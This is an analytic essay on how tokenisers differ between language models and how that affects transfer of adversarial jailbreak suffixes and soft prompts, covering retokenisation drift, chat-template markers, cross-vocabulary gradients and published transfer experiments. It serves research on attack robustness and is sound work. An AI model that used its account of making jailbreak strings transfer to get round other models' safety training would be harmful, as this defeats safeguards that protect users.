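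Each way of handling digits has drawbacks. If the algorithm learns numbers like any other text, a frequent number such as a recent year may become one token while the next number up takes two. Splitting every number into single digits is consistent but uses many tokens for long numbers. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that groups of three are natural for mathematics but less so for dates. I have some doubt about mathematics, because the groups start from the left, so 1066 becomes 106 and 6, although people write it as 1,066. The groups match the commas only when the number of digits is a multiple of three.

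Spaces matter most for computer code. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so a line may start with eight or twelve spaces. GPT-2's tokeniser gives each of those spaces its own token. The tokenisers of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o learned tokens for runs of spaces, while the developers of Gemma 2 and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, added such tokens by hand. The tokenisers of mBERT and XGLM reduce any run to a single space, which removes the indentation and leaves a model little chance of reading Python properly.

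### Unknown characters and chat markers

Twelve of the 14 tokenisers in the comparison can spell out any character in bytes. Of the other two, mBERT's replaces unknown characters with a placeholder and TokenMonster skips them. A rare emoji could therefore reach one model as four byte tokens, another as a placeholder and a third not at all. This is probably a minor cause of difference among current chat models, since nearly all of them can fall back on bytes.

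Special tokens are a common reason vocabularies differ between models. A chat model needs markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, where its own answer starts, and sometimes where it is calling a tool such as a web search. Developers add these markers to the vocabulary by hand, each with its own ID, and the chat software inserts them around the user's text.

The vocabularies of GPT-4o and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, differ almost only in their special tokens. The code in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation of an independent version of OpenAI's tokeniser library, includes both. They use the same merges and the same rule for splitting text into chunks, but gpt-oss has additional special tokens for its chat format. An ordinary sentence gets identical token IDs from both, though the markers around it can differ. That could matter for an adversarial suffix, which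 sits at the end of the user's text, right next to a marker.

Special tokens also explain why sources disagree about the size of a vocabulary. GPT-4o's has 199,998 ordinary tokens and two special tokens, which makes 200,000. One of the special tokens has the ID 200018, and IDs start at 0, so an embedding table with a row for every possible ID needs at least 200,019 rows. A post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* points out a similar discrepancy in the company's software, where one method of getting the vocabulary size usually leaves out added tokens and another includes them. A small difference between two published sizes is therefore poor evidence that the tokenisers split text differently.

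### Why developers build new tokenisers

Vocabularies usually differ because developers are trying to fit more text into fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens for the same text lowers a model's running costs and lets it take in more text at once. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and measured how much text that came to with each tokeniser.

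| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Text in 100 billion tokens | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 GB | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 GB | 2.6 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 GB | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 GB | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 GB | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 GB | 4.7 |

GPT-4o's tokeniser fits about 77% more of this text mixture into each token than GPT-2's. Vocabulary size explains only part of such differences. mBERT's tokeniser has a smaller vocabulary than Qwen 3's but does better because it needs fewer tokens for Turkish and Farsi words, which make up a good part of the mixture. Larger vocabularies also bring diminishing returns. Gemma 2's tokeniser has 56,000 more entries than GPT-4o's but fits less than 1% more text into each token.

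A developer who wants a model to handle more languages or write code has good reason to learn a new vocabulary from a sample that includes those languages or code. Changing the rule for splitting numbers into tokens is another reason, since it makes many existing tokens unusable.

Developers do not always choose a tokeniser that shortens sequences. Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, has an updated tokeniser that Anthropic said "improves how the model processes text" but turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token stayed the same, so some users pay more for the same text. Anthropic reported that the model used fewer tokens overall on an internal coding test, which may offset the increase for some kinds of work.

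OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, an analysis by a company that passes users' requests on to many models, puts the increase at 32–34% for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens and 42–45% for smaller ones. The second range is above Anthropic's maximum. However, OpenRouter compared each model's token counts with those from OpenRouter's own tokeniser, rather than running both models' tokenisers on the same texts, so a change in what users were sending could account for some of the gap.

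### Why others reuse old ones

Many developers of open models use an existing tokeniser instead of building one. Altıntaş and colleagues say tokeniser design is often an afterthought. Meta's OPT uses GPT-2's tokeniser. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a tokeniser for GPT-NeoX-20B and reused it for its Pythia models. The company MosaicML then adopted it for MPT-7B-8k. An existing tokeniser is free to use and already works with common software, and other people's use has exposed its faults. Two models that share a tokeniser are also easier to compare, because a difference between them can't come from the way they split text.

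Other developers borrow only part of a tokeniser. Llama 3.2 uses GPT-4's rules for splitting text into chunks, and Qwen 3 uses all of them except the one that groups digits in threes. Mistral's Tekken tokeniser follows most of GPT-4o's rules but treats contractions differently and splits numbers into single digits. These models have separate vocabularies, but their similar rules force many token boundaries in the same places, so they probably share more splits than their vocabularies would suggest.

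Developers most often reuse vocabularies within their own range of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. According to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a later version of the same independent library, both models use the vocabulary of DeepSeek's previous generation, V3, with new special tokens. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, keeps the vocabulary of Kimi K2. The library lists one vocabulary for all OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, although GPT-4 had a different one.

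A model's name is a poor guide to its tokeniser. OPT splits text exactly as GPT-2 does, although a rival company made it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company but split text differently.

### Tokenisers of current models

The table covers model families from 2025 and 2026.

| Model family | Developer | Vocabulary size | Algorithm | Tokeniser public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 199,998, plus special tokens | BPE | Yes |
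| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 199,998, plus a larger set of special tokens | BPE | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, and Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No, only token counts |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 262,000 | BPE or Unigram | Yes |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 151,646 | BPE | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Same as V3, plus special tokens | BPE | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Same as K2, plus special tokens | BPE | Yes |

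The evidence for these rows varies in quality. OpenAI's changelog for its tokeniser library, archived in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*, records support for GPT-5. The rows for the later GPT models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 rely on the independent library, whose maintainers could be wrong about a model they didn't build.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gives the same vocabulary size for all five sizes of the model. Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 supports over 140 languages, which helps to explain why its vocabulary is the largest in the table. The algorithm is less certain, because Altıntaş and colleagues noticed that Google's paper on Gemma 2 describes Unigram while the version on Hugging Face specifies BPE. An evaluator who needs to know how a Gemma model splits a string should run the tokeniser instead of relying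 on the description.

That requires few resources for any public tokeniser, because its files are separate from the model's weights. For instance, the script in the forum thread about gpt-oss compares the token IDs from two libraries without downloading the 120-billion-parameter model.

Only a much weaker check is possible for Claude, because the free service described in Anthropic's *Token counting* documentation returns the number of tokens in a message but not the tokens themselves. According to the same page, the Fable and Mythos models share the tokeniser introduced with Opus 4.7, which produces roughly 30% more tokens than those of earlier models. So the splits must have changed for a great deal of text. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Opus 4.7 is, as far as he can tell, the first Claude model to change its tokeniser. His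 caution is sensible, because two tokenisers can produce the same number of tokens but split the text differently. For example, "lowest_" has two tokens whether it is split as low + est_ or lo + west_.

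## Measuring how far two tokenisers disagree

Some measures of the disagreement between two tokenisers compare their vocabularies, and others compare how the tokenisers split the same text. The two kinds of measure can give very different results, as they do for the toy tokenisers learned from corpus A and corpus B.

### Comparing vocabularies

Directional vocabulary overlap is the share of one tokeniser's tokens that also exist in the other's vocabulary:

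overlap of V₁ in V₂ = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁|

Here |V₁| is the number of tokens in the first vocabulary and |V₁ ∩ V₂| is the number in both vocabularies. After five merges each, tokeniser A has 16 tokens, tokeniser B has 13, and they share nine. The shared tokens make up 9/16 = 56% of A's vocabulary and 9/13 = 69% of B's.

The symmetric version, called the Jaccard index, divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that appear in at least one of the vocabularies:

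J = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

Together, the toy vocabularies contain 16 + 13 − 9 = 20 distinct tokens, so J is 9/20 = 45%. J can never exceed the lower of the two directional figures.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Alignment*, give all three numbers for several pairs of open models.

| First and second model | Shared tokens | First's tokens in second | Second's tokens in first | J |
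|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 131,612 | 87% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 and GLM-Z1 | 123,118 | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.7 and Qwen 3.6 | 121,757 | 74% | 49% | 42% |

Qwen 3's vocabulary is closer to that of its successor, Qwen 3.5, than to that of GLM-Z1, a model from the rival company Z.ai, when measured by directional overlap, but the Jaccard index gives the opposite ranking. Directional overlap is high because Qwen 3.5 kept most of Qwen 3's tokens. The Jaccard index is lower because Qwen 3.5 also added many new ones, growing the vocabulary from 151,669 tokens to 248,077, so the shared tokens are only about half of the combined list.

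The share of the source's vocabulary that also appears in the target's is the more useful figure for questions about transfer, because a search on the source can select only the source's tokens. But a target may have a token in its vocabulary and not use it when splitting a particular string, as with tokeniser A's s, t and _ in "lowest".

### Comparing splits of the same text

Token consistency is the share of a string's tokens under one tokeniser that also appear when another tokeniser splits that string. This share can also change when the tokenisers are swapped, since the two splits may differ in length. Boundary agreement compares the positions at which the tokenisers split the text. The table applies both measures to "lowest" and "slow", with an underscore marking the end of each word.

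| | "lowest" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Split by tokeniser A | low + est_ | s + low + _ |
| Split by tokeniser B | lowe + s + t + _ | s + lo + w + _ |
| A's tokens that B also produces | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| B's tokens that A also produces | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A's boundaries that B shares | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| B's boundaries that A shares | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

So two tokenisers with a vocabulary overlap of 56% or 69% can still disagree completely on how to split a given word. They disagree less on "slow", where tokeniser B keeps all of A's boundaries and adds one inside "low", so one of A's three tokens is missing from B's split.

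Token consistency ignores order, so it can miss a disagreement. If one tokeniser splits "hahaha" into haha + ha and another into ha + haha, consistency is 100% in both directions, although the splits have no boundary in common.

Researchers often combine the two boundary shares into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the first tokeniser's boundaries that the second also makes and R is the share in the other direction. "Slow" scores 0.8 and "lowest" scores 0. The formula comes from work that compares a tokeniser's splits with the meaningful parts of words. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) uses the example *kitaplarımızda* ("in our books"), whose four parts end after characters 5, 8, 12 and 14. A tokeniser that also splits *kitap* into *ki* and *tap* makes all four of these splits but adds a fifth, so P is 4/5 and R is 1.

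Position 14 is the end of the word, where any two tokenisers agree if they process the word on its own, so a comparison should leave it out. Otherwise "lowest" would score 1 of 2 and 1 of 4 instead of zero.

Words that both tokenisers leave whole have no internal boundaries to compare, so a measure must either count them as agreement or leave them out. This choice can change the result considerably. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) tested new ways of marking where words begin and end, and scored each tokeniser's boundaries against the meaningful parts of English words. Their new BPE tokenisers scored higher than the conventional one when unsplit words counted as correct (about 0.65 against 0.19), but lower when those words were left out (0.05 against 0.11). In a comparison of two tokenisers, it seems right to count unsplit words as agreement,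 because both models receive the word as a single token.

Tokens per word is a cruder measure, since it describes each tokeniser separately. Similar averages in one language do not show that two tokenisers work alike. Altıntaş and colleagues calculated the measure from translations of the same sentences. GPT-2's tokeniser averages 1.30 tokens per English word and BLOOM's 1.31, but for Chinese the figures are 3.54 and 1.16.

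The difference in average token counts sets a minimum for how far two tokenisers disagree. If one produces 30% more tokens than the other from the same text, at least 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of its boundaries must be absent from the other's split. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 30% for Claude's newer tokeniser, from which an outsider can infer little more than this minimum.

### Overlaps between six vocabularies

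A January 2026 comparison gives directional overlaps for six tokenisers, including the one used by Baichuan 2, a Chinese open model. Each row shows the percentage of one tokeniser's vocabulary that also appears in the others. GPT-3.5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4.

| Tokeniser | Size | In Llama 2 | In GPT-4 | In Baichuan 2 | In Llama 3 | In Qwen | In Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
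| Llama 2 | 32,000 | – | 54 | 46 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 100,263 | 14 | – | 39 | 100 | 99 | 68 |
| Baichuan 2 | 125,696 | 10 | 31 | – | 34 | 53 | 51 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 12 | 78 | 34 | – | 86 | 67 |
| Qwen | 151,643 | 11 | 66 | 45 | 72 | – | 65 |
| Gemini Pro | 256,000 | 9 | 26 | 25 | 33 | 38 | – |

Llama 3's vocabulary contains 100% of GPT-4's 100,263 tokens, to the nearest percent, but only 78% of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens are in GPT-4's vocabulary. This is because Meta built on GPT-4's vocabulary, as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out. Qwen's vocabulary contains 99% of GPT-4's tokens, which suggests that Alibaba did much the same.

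The 30 percentages average 49%. Differences in vocabulary size account for a good part of the shortfall from 100%. Gemini Pro's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, so at most 12.5% of it could be in Llama 2's, and the actual figure is 9%. Even if every larger vocabulary in the table contained every smaller one, the average would be only 77%.

### A count that depends on the direction

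The number of shared tokens should be the same whichever model's percentage is used to calculate it. For most pairs in the table it is, within rounding. For example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 share about 100,300 tokens by one calculation and 100,000 by the other. But the figures for Llama 2 and Qwen disagree, since 60% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens is 19,200, while 11% of Qwen's 151,643 is about 16,700. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 59.5% of Llama 2's vocabulary is still 19,040 tokens and 11.5% of Qwen's is only about 17,440.

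All five pairs that include Llama 2 have the same fault, and always in the same direction.

| Llama 2 compared with | Shared tokens, from Llama 2's percentage | Shared tokens, from the other's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19,200 | 16,700 |
| GPT-4 | 17,300 | 14,000 |
| Gemini Pro | 27,200 | 23,000 |
| Llama 3 | 19,200 | 15,400 |
| Baichuan 2 | 14,700 | 12,600 |

Nine of the other ten pairs are consistent, and the tenth (Qwen and Baichuan 2) is off by about 230 tokens. The unidentified error mainly concerns Llama 2.

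The most likely cause is the way tokenisers record spaces. Most vocabularies store a common word twice, once with the space before it and once without. Llama 2's files mark that space with ▁, while GPT-style files use Ġ. Comparing the two requires converting these symbols first, and a common method is to delete them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) deletes them, along with the ## that WordPiece puts on pieces that continue a word.

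Deleting the symbols turns Llama 2's ▁house and house into the same string, which shortens its list of 32,000 entries. If the 60% is a share of the shorter list, multiplying it by 32,000 gives too many shared tokens. Deleting the symbols from every vocabulary would not produce this pattern, because larger vocabularies have room for both forms of more words and would probably shrink by at least as much. Llama 2's tokens must therefore have lost more of their leading spaces than the others did. That could easily happen if the software that converts single tokens to text drops the leading space for one tokeniser and keeps it for the rest.

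The numbers fit this explanation, since a list of between 26,300 and 26,900 distinct strings would reconcile all five pairs. About 17% of Llama 2's entries would then be duplicates apart from a space. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) puts near duplicates at 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, but it also counts tokens that differ only in capital letters or plural endings, so 17% for spaces alone is believable. In Land and Meister's conventional tokenisers, which have about 35,000 tokens, duplicates of this sort take up 18–39% of the vocabulary. The rounded percentages are too imprecise to prove the explanation, and only the code behind the table could settle the matter.

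A separate count suggests that the choice of method matters even more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Llama 3 share 9,651 tokens, or 30% of Llama 2's vocabulary. The two calculations from the six-tokeniser table give 48% and 60% for the same pair. Leaving the space symbols in place would explain the lower count, because no token that starts with ▁ could then match one that starts with Ġ.

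Deleting the symbols also has a drawback, because it treats " together" and "together" as the same token when they are different inputs to a model. Land and Meister note that GPT-4's tokeniser keeps " together" as one token but splits "together" into "to" and "gether". They count 5,178 words that it keeps whole only with the leading space or only without it. A better method converts every space symbol to the same one and leaves it attached to the token. Liu and colleagues convert equivalent symbols to a common form, then pair each token with at most one token in the other vocabulary, so the number of pairs is the same whichever vocabulary they start from.

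### Why the overlap understates agreement

Vocabulary overlap counts every token equally, although a tokeniser uses some tokens thousands of times as often as others. Different developers' vocabularies probably share the short, common pieces of English and differ mostly in longer, rarer tokens, such as names, fragments of code and words from other languages.

*Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (2024) found about 18,000 tokens shared by all six of its models. That is only 14% of a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, but it is likely to include most of the everyday tokens. The choice of software also affects which rarer tokens a vocabulary includes. In *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), vocabularies from two libraries' versions of BPE overlapped by only 76% for English and 62% for a multilingual sample, perhaps because the libraries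 prepare text differently.

One correction is to count how often a tokeniser uses the shared tokens in real text:

F = occurrences of shared tokens / occurrences of all tokens

*False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) uses this measure to compare languages under one tokeniser, but the measure works equally well for two tokenisers and one text. Two of the study's settings had the same number of shared tokens, but F was substantially higher in one. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) also weights tokens by use, and leaves out punctuation and spaces because they would otherwise dominate the shared part.

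F still measures whether a token is available to the other tokeniser, not whether that tokeniser would use it. The share of words that each tokeniser splits, which Altıntaş and colleagues also report, gives a direct estimate of agreement. The tokenisers of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o each split about 20% of English words. Even if they never split the same word, about 60% of words would be single tokens under both. Gemma 2's tokeniser splits 11% and mBERT's 10%, so those two must agree on at least 79%.

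These minimums hold only for languages that the tokenisers cover well. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits 72% of Turkish words and GPT-4o's splits 71%, so these rates don't guarantee that the two agree on any word.

Adversarial strings kept on average 81 to 84% of their tokens across vocabularies, although nonsense strings might be expected to do much worse than English prose. This is far above the average overlap of 49% between the vocabularies themselves. However, the figure for adversarial strings includes closely related pairs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, and unrelated tokenisers will agree less.

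## What changes when a string passes from one model to another

An adversarial string starts as a list of tokens that a search selected on the source model. The source's tokeniser decodes the list into text, and the target's tokeniser encodes that text again:

x = decode_S(t), then u = encode_T(x)

Here t is the list of source tokens, x is the text, and u is the list of target tokens. The subscripts S and T stand for source and target. Only x passes between the models, so the target does not receive the token boundaries used in the search.

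### The source's tokeniser may not return the same tokens

Normally, encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) includes this property, decode(encode(x)) = x, in its formal definition of a tokeniser. Some tokenisers, such as XGLM's, are exceptions because they alter the text before splitting it, as *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) mentions in a footnote.

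The reverse, decoding a list of tokens and then encoding the text, is much less reliable. It returns the same list only if that list was the canonical tokenisation of its text. The vocabulary that byte-pair encoding learned from corpus A in five merges allows 12 ways to write "lowest", because there are three ways to write "low" (l + o + w, lo + w, and low) and four ways to write the ending (e + s + t + _, es + t + _, est + _, and est_). The tokeniser always encodes "lowest" as low + est_, so the other 11 ways are lost when the text is encoded again. If a search selects lo + w + est_, for example, those tokens decode to "lowest", which the same tokeniser encodes as low + est_.

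Large models have the same problem. Llama 3's tokeniser has a single token for "122", so the token "12" is never followed by the token "2" in text it encodes (*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, 2025). A search on Llama 3 could still put those two tokens side by side.

Developers know the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training adjusts it according to their scores. Some training software stores the answers as text and encodes them again later, which can produce different tokens. *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post from LMSYS, a group that develops open software for language models, gives the example of a model that generates the tokens "Hel" and "lo", which are re-encoded as the single token "Hello". NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* adds a case in which the token boundary moves, where "Ski" + "nny"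 may become "Skin" + "ny". The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call this "retokenization drift".

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes such failures as occasional. They are probably more common for adversarial strings, because a model trained on canonical text mostly generates canonical tokens, while a search selects tokens for their effect, whether or not they are canonical.

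If a tokeniser splits a string differently from the intended tokens, adding text after the string does not restore the intended split. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves this for Unigram and WordPiece. Suppose a Unigram tokeniser chooses low + est_ over lo + w + est_ because the first split has a higher probability. Adding the same token to both multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the first is still more probable. Under WordPiece, the longest match at the point where the two splits first differ is still available whatever text follows, so the tokeniser still chooses it.

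A fair test of transfer gives both models the adversarial string as text. Someone with an open model can instead feed it token IDs directly and record a success that the same model would not repeat if it received the string as text, because its tokenizer would split the text into different tokens. If the string then fails on a second model, the result looks like a failure to transfer, even though the text would have failed on the first model too.

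### Boundaries move in the target

The toy tokenisers from corpus A and corpus B show the whole path.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The search on A selects | lo + w + est_ |
| A's tokeniser decodes this to | lowest |
| A's tokeniser encodes the text as | low + est_ |
| B's tokeniser encodes the text as | lowe + s + t + _ |

The target receives none of the selected tokens, and it has had less training on the tokens it receives instead. If each model is trained on the same corpus as its tokeniser, low occurs 7 times and est_ 9 times in model A's training data. In model B's training data, s and the end marker occur 9 times each and t 5 times, but lowe never occurs, because every lowe in corpus B has become part of lower_. Real models train on far more text, so a token with no occurrences at all is unusual, but a split can easily replace a common token with several that are rare in that position.

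Retokenisation can also help the search. If the target's tokeniser had stopped after four merges on corpus A, it would have no token for low and would encode "lowest" as lo + w + est_. The target would then receive exactly the tokens that the search selected, even though the source's own tokeniser does not produce them.

Changing one token for the source model can change several for the target model. Suppose the search replaces est_ with the end marker, which turns low + est_ into low + _ on the source. On the target, lowe + s + t + _ becomes lo + w + _, so only the end marker stays the same. A search that improves a string one token at a time on the source may therefore change most of a word's tokens at once on the target.

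### Neighbouring text and chat formatting

The text on either side of the string can change how a tokeniser splits it. After ten merges, corpus A's vocabulary contains newest_ as one token. If a request ends in "new" and the search's first token is est_, with no space between them, the tokeniser joins the two into newest_, and est_ is no longer a separate token. Similarly, Llama 3's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it keeps "122" whole, but if the preceding text ends in a 5, the number becomes "5122" and is split into 512 and 2.

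Chat software adds its own text to the prompt, and two programs can encode that text differently. Llama 2's format marks the start of the user's turn with `[INST]`, which the tokeniser splits into ordinary tokens. The hamel.dev blog post *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two common programs. One encodes the marker by itself and then joins the lists of tokens, which gives the opening bracket the ID 518. The other joins the marker to the one before it and encodes them together, which gives the bracket the ID 29961. Both IDs decode to the same bracket.

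The end of the string matters more for a suffix, because the marker that closes the user's turn comes straight after it. In the chat format that Meade and colleagues used for Starling, this marker is a special token, which never merges with the text around it. In the format they used for Koala, a space and the plain text "GPT:" follow the user's text. A suffix that ends in a space would then put two spaces in a row, and some tokenisers have a single token for that.

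Chat templates, the scripts that turn a conversation into one piece of text, can also change the characters themselves. LMSYS mention templates that trim spaces from messages, and one that rewrites a model's request to a tool with a space after every comma and colon. This rewriting changes the request's token IDs without changing its meaning.

The tokens at the start and end of the string can vary even between two copies of the same model if different software runs them. Researchers who report transfer results without specifying the chat format leave out part of the input.

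### The same token has a different embedding

A string can have a different effect on another model even when both models split it into the same tokens. GPT-Neo, an open model from EleutherAI, uses GPT-2's tokeniser, so both models receive the same token IDs for ordinary text. But each model looks up those IDs in its own embedding table, which it learned in a separate training run along with the layers that use it.

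Two models could also receive different tokens and still respond to the text in the same way. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* uses the term tokenisation invariance for the ideal case in which a model gives the same output however a text is split. If the target model had this property, splitting an adversarial string differently would not make it less effective. The string could still fail, because the target might respond to the same text differently from the original model.

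So a transfer can fail for reasons other than the tokeniser, and even when token consistency is high, the surviving tokens may no longer have the effect the search selected them for.

### Gradients over different vocabularies

Vocabularies also limit the search for adversarial strings. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, guided their search with a gradient. For each position in the string, this gradient contains one number per token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the model's output would change if that token had more weight there.

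A model with Llama 2's vocabulary produces 32,000 numbers per position and a Gemma model produces about 256,000, so the two lists cannot be added. Even if the lengths matched, the fifth number might belong to "low" in one list and "we" in the other. Using only the tokens that both vocabularies contain would still leave the positions mismatched. In "lowest", the second position belongs to est_ for tokeniser A and to s for tokeniser B, so the sum would combine estimates about different parts of the word.

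Zou and colleagues can add the gradients of two models directly if the models share a tokeniser, even if they differ in size. The two versions of Vicuna they used have embeddings of 4,096 and 5,120 numbers, but the gradients have the same length because each has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues note that this does not hold for attacks that change embeddings directly.

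Meade and colleagues used 21 sets of source models, of which 16 contain a single model. Four of the other five combine two models from the same family (Gemma, Llama 2, Starling or Vicuna), and the fifth combines Vicuna with Guanaco, which has the same vocabulary. Their six models with the most thorough safety training could form 15 pairs, but only three of those pairs share a tokeniser. They found that strings from these three pairs did not transfer consistently to other models. Because each pair consists of closely related models, this finding is no evidence about what a search over more varied models would produce.

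### Why changes to the input can transfer

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why some attacks transfer and others don't. They argue that changes to a model's input, such as text, can transfer between models that behave alike, but that changes to its internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes from the input) transfer only if the models' representations also line up.

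Their mathematical model is a network that computes a representation φ(x) of H numbers from an input x, and then an output

f(x) = w·φ(x).

Here w is a list of H weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A second network uses a transformed representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and compensates with the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

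(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The networks give the same output for every input, so any change to x has exactly the same effect on both.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers δ to the representation itself. The first network's output changes by w·δ, but the second's changes by (Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ). The transfer ratio R is the second change divided by the first:

R = w·(Qδ) / w·δ

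Among all lists δ of a given length, the one with the greatest effect on the first network points in the same direction as w. Substituting a multiple of w for δ gives

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If Q is a rotation, Qw has the same length as w, and R is the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, half of the effect transfers. At 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the change pushes the second network the wrong way.

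For a random rotation in H dimensions, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. R then behaves like a single coordinate of a random list of H numbers whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, the average of R is 0 and the average of R² is 1/H, so the standard deviation of R is 1/√H. When H is large, R roughly follows a normal distribution, for which the average distance from zero is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The expected size of the ratio is therefore

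E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 0.012. On average only about 1.2% of the effect reaches the second network, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. Strong transfer is extremely unlikely, because

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2).

At this width, the chance that even a tenth of the effect transfers, in either direction, is below three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the harm as falling exponentially with H, but their formulas show an exponential fall only in the chance of strong transfer. The average size of the harm falls much more slowly, halving each time H quadruples.

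The first half of the theory is true by construction, since two networks that always give the same output must share their mistakes. The second half depends on the rotation being random. According to the paper, real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Models that come from the same parent, however, differ by much less than a random rotation. The theory clearly explains how the two kinds of attack could differ in whether they transfer, but only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

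### Soft prompts

The first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Changes to the images worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, or slightly worse. Changes to the classifiers' internal representations mostly failed to transfer, though some made at the first layer had a partial effect.

The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of embeddings that training adjusts directly, so their entries need not match any token in the vocabulary. Each soft prompt had 80 embeddings and was placed before the request. Because an embedding must have the right length for the model that receives it, the experiments sorted eight models into three groups, with the same embedding length within each group.

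| Width | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama3.2-1B |
| 4,096 | An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B |
| 5,120 | Llama2-13B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Nemo |

They attacked each model five times and tried the resulting soft prompts on the other models in its group. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how harmful and helpful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The vast majority of soft prompts that worked on the source model failed on the others, and most did not raise the rating at all. Success on the source model also varied considerably between attempts, which the paper lists as a limitation.

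This result helps separate segmentation from meaning. A soft prompt never becomes text, so no tokeniser can split it differently. The target receives exactly the same 80 lists of numbers as the source but responds differently.

The comparison with text is weaker because Gupta and colleagues did not run a text attack on these eight models. They cite earlier results from Zou and colleagues, who used different models and judged answers differently. The contrast between text and soft prompts could therefore be partly due to the choice of models.

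A follow-up experiment supports the idea that transfer requires the models' representations to be aligned. It used 13 models: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four versions saved from each of three runs that trained it further on different datasets. Soft prompts transferred consistently among the models tested, often working as well as they did on the source model.

They then compared the models' representations of 100 ordinary texts using two measures. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged over 0.9 for pairs among the 13 related models and under 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between texts in one model's representations with those in another's. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent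 pairs.

These numbers fit the theory better than the paper makes clear. Rotating a representation leaves CKA unchanged but can reduce cosine similarity to near zero. If independent models learned similar relations between texts but stored them in differently rotated forms, we would expect high CKA and low cosine similarity between them. CKA alone would then be a poor predictor of whether a soft prompt transfers.

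### Text on 16 vision-language models

The last experiment with text used 16 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each combines an image encoder with an existing language model from the Gemma, Mistral or Llama families. Other researchers had found that adversarial images made on some of these models hardly ever worked on the rest, even when made on eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues tested whether adversarial text would transfer more often.

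The researchers searched for suffixes on two models from the same family at a time, using 25 harmful requests, then tested each suffix on the 14 remaining models with different requests and no images. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer tended to be stronger when the target contained the same language model as the source, but sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

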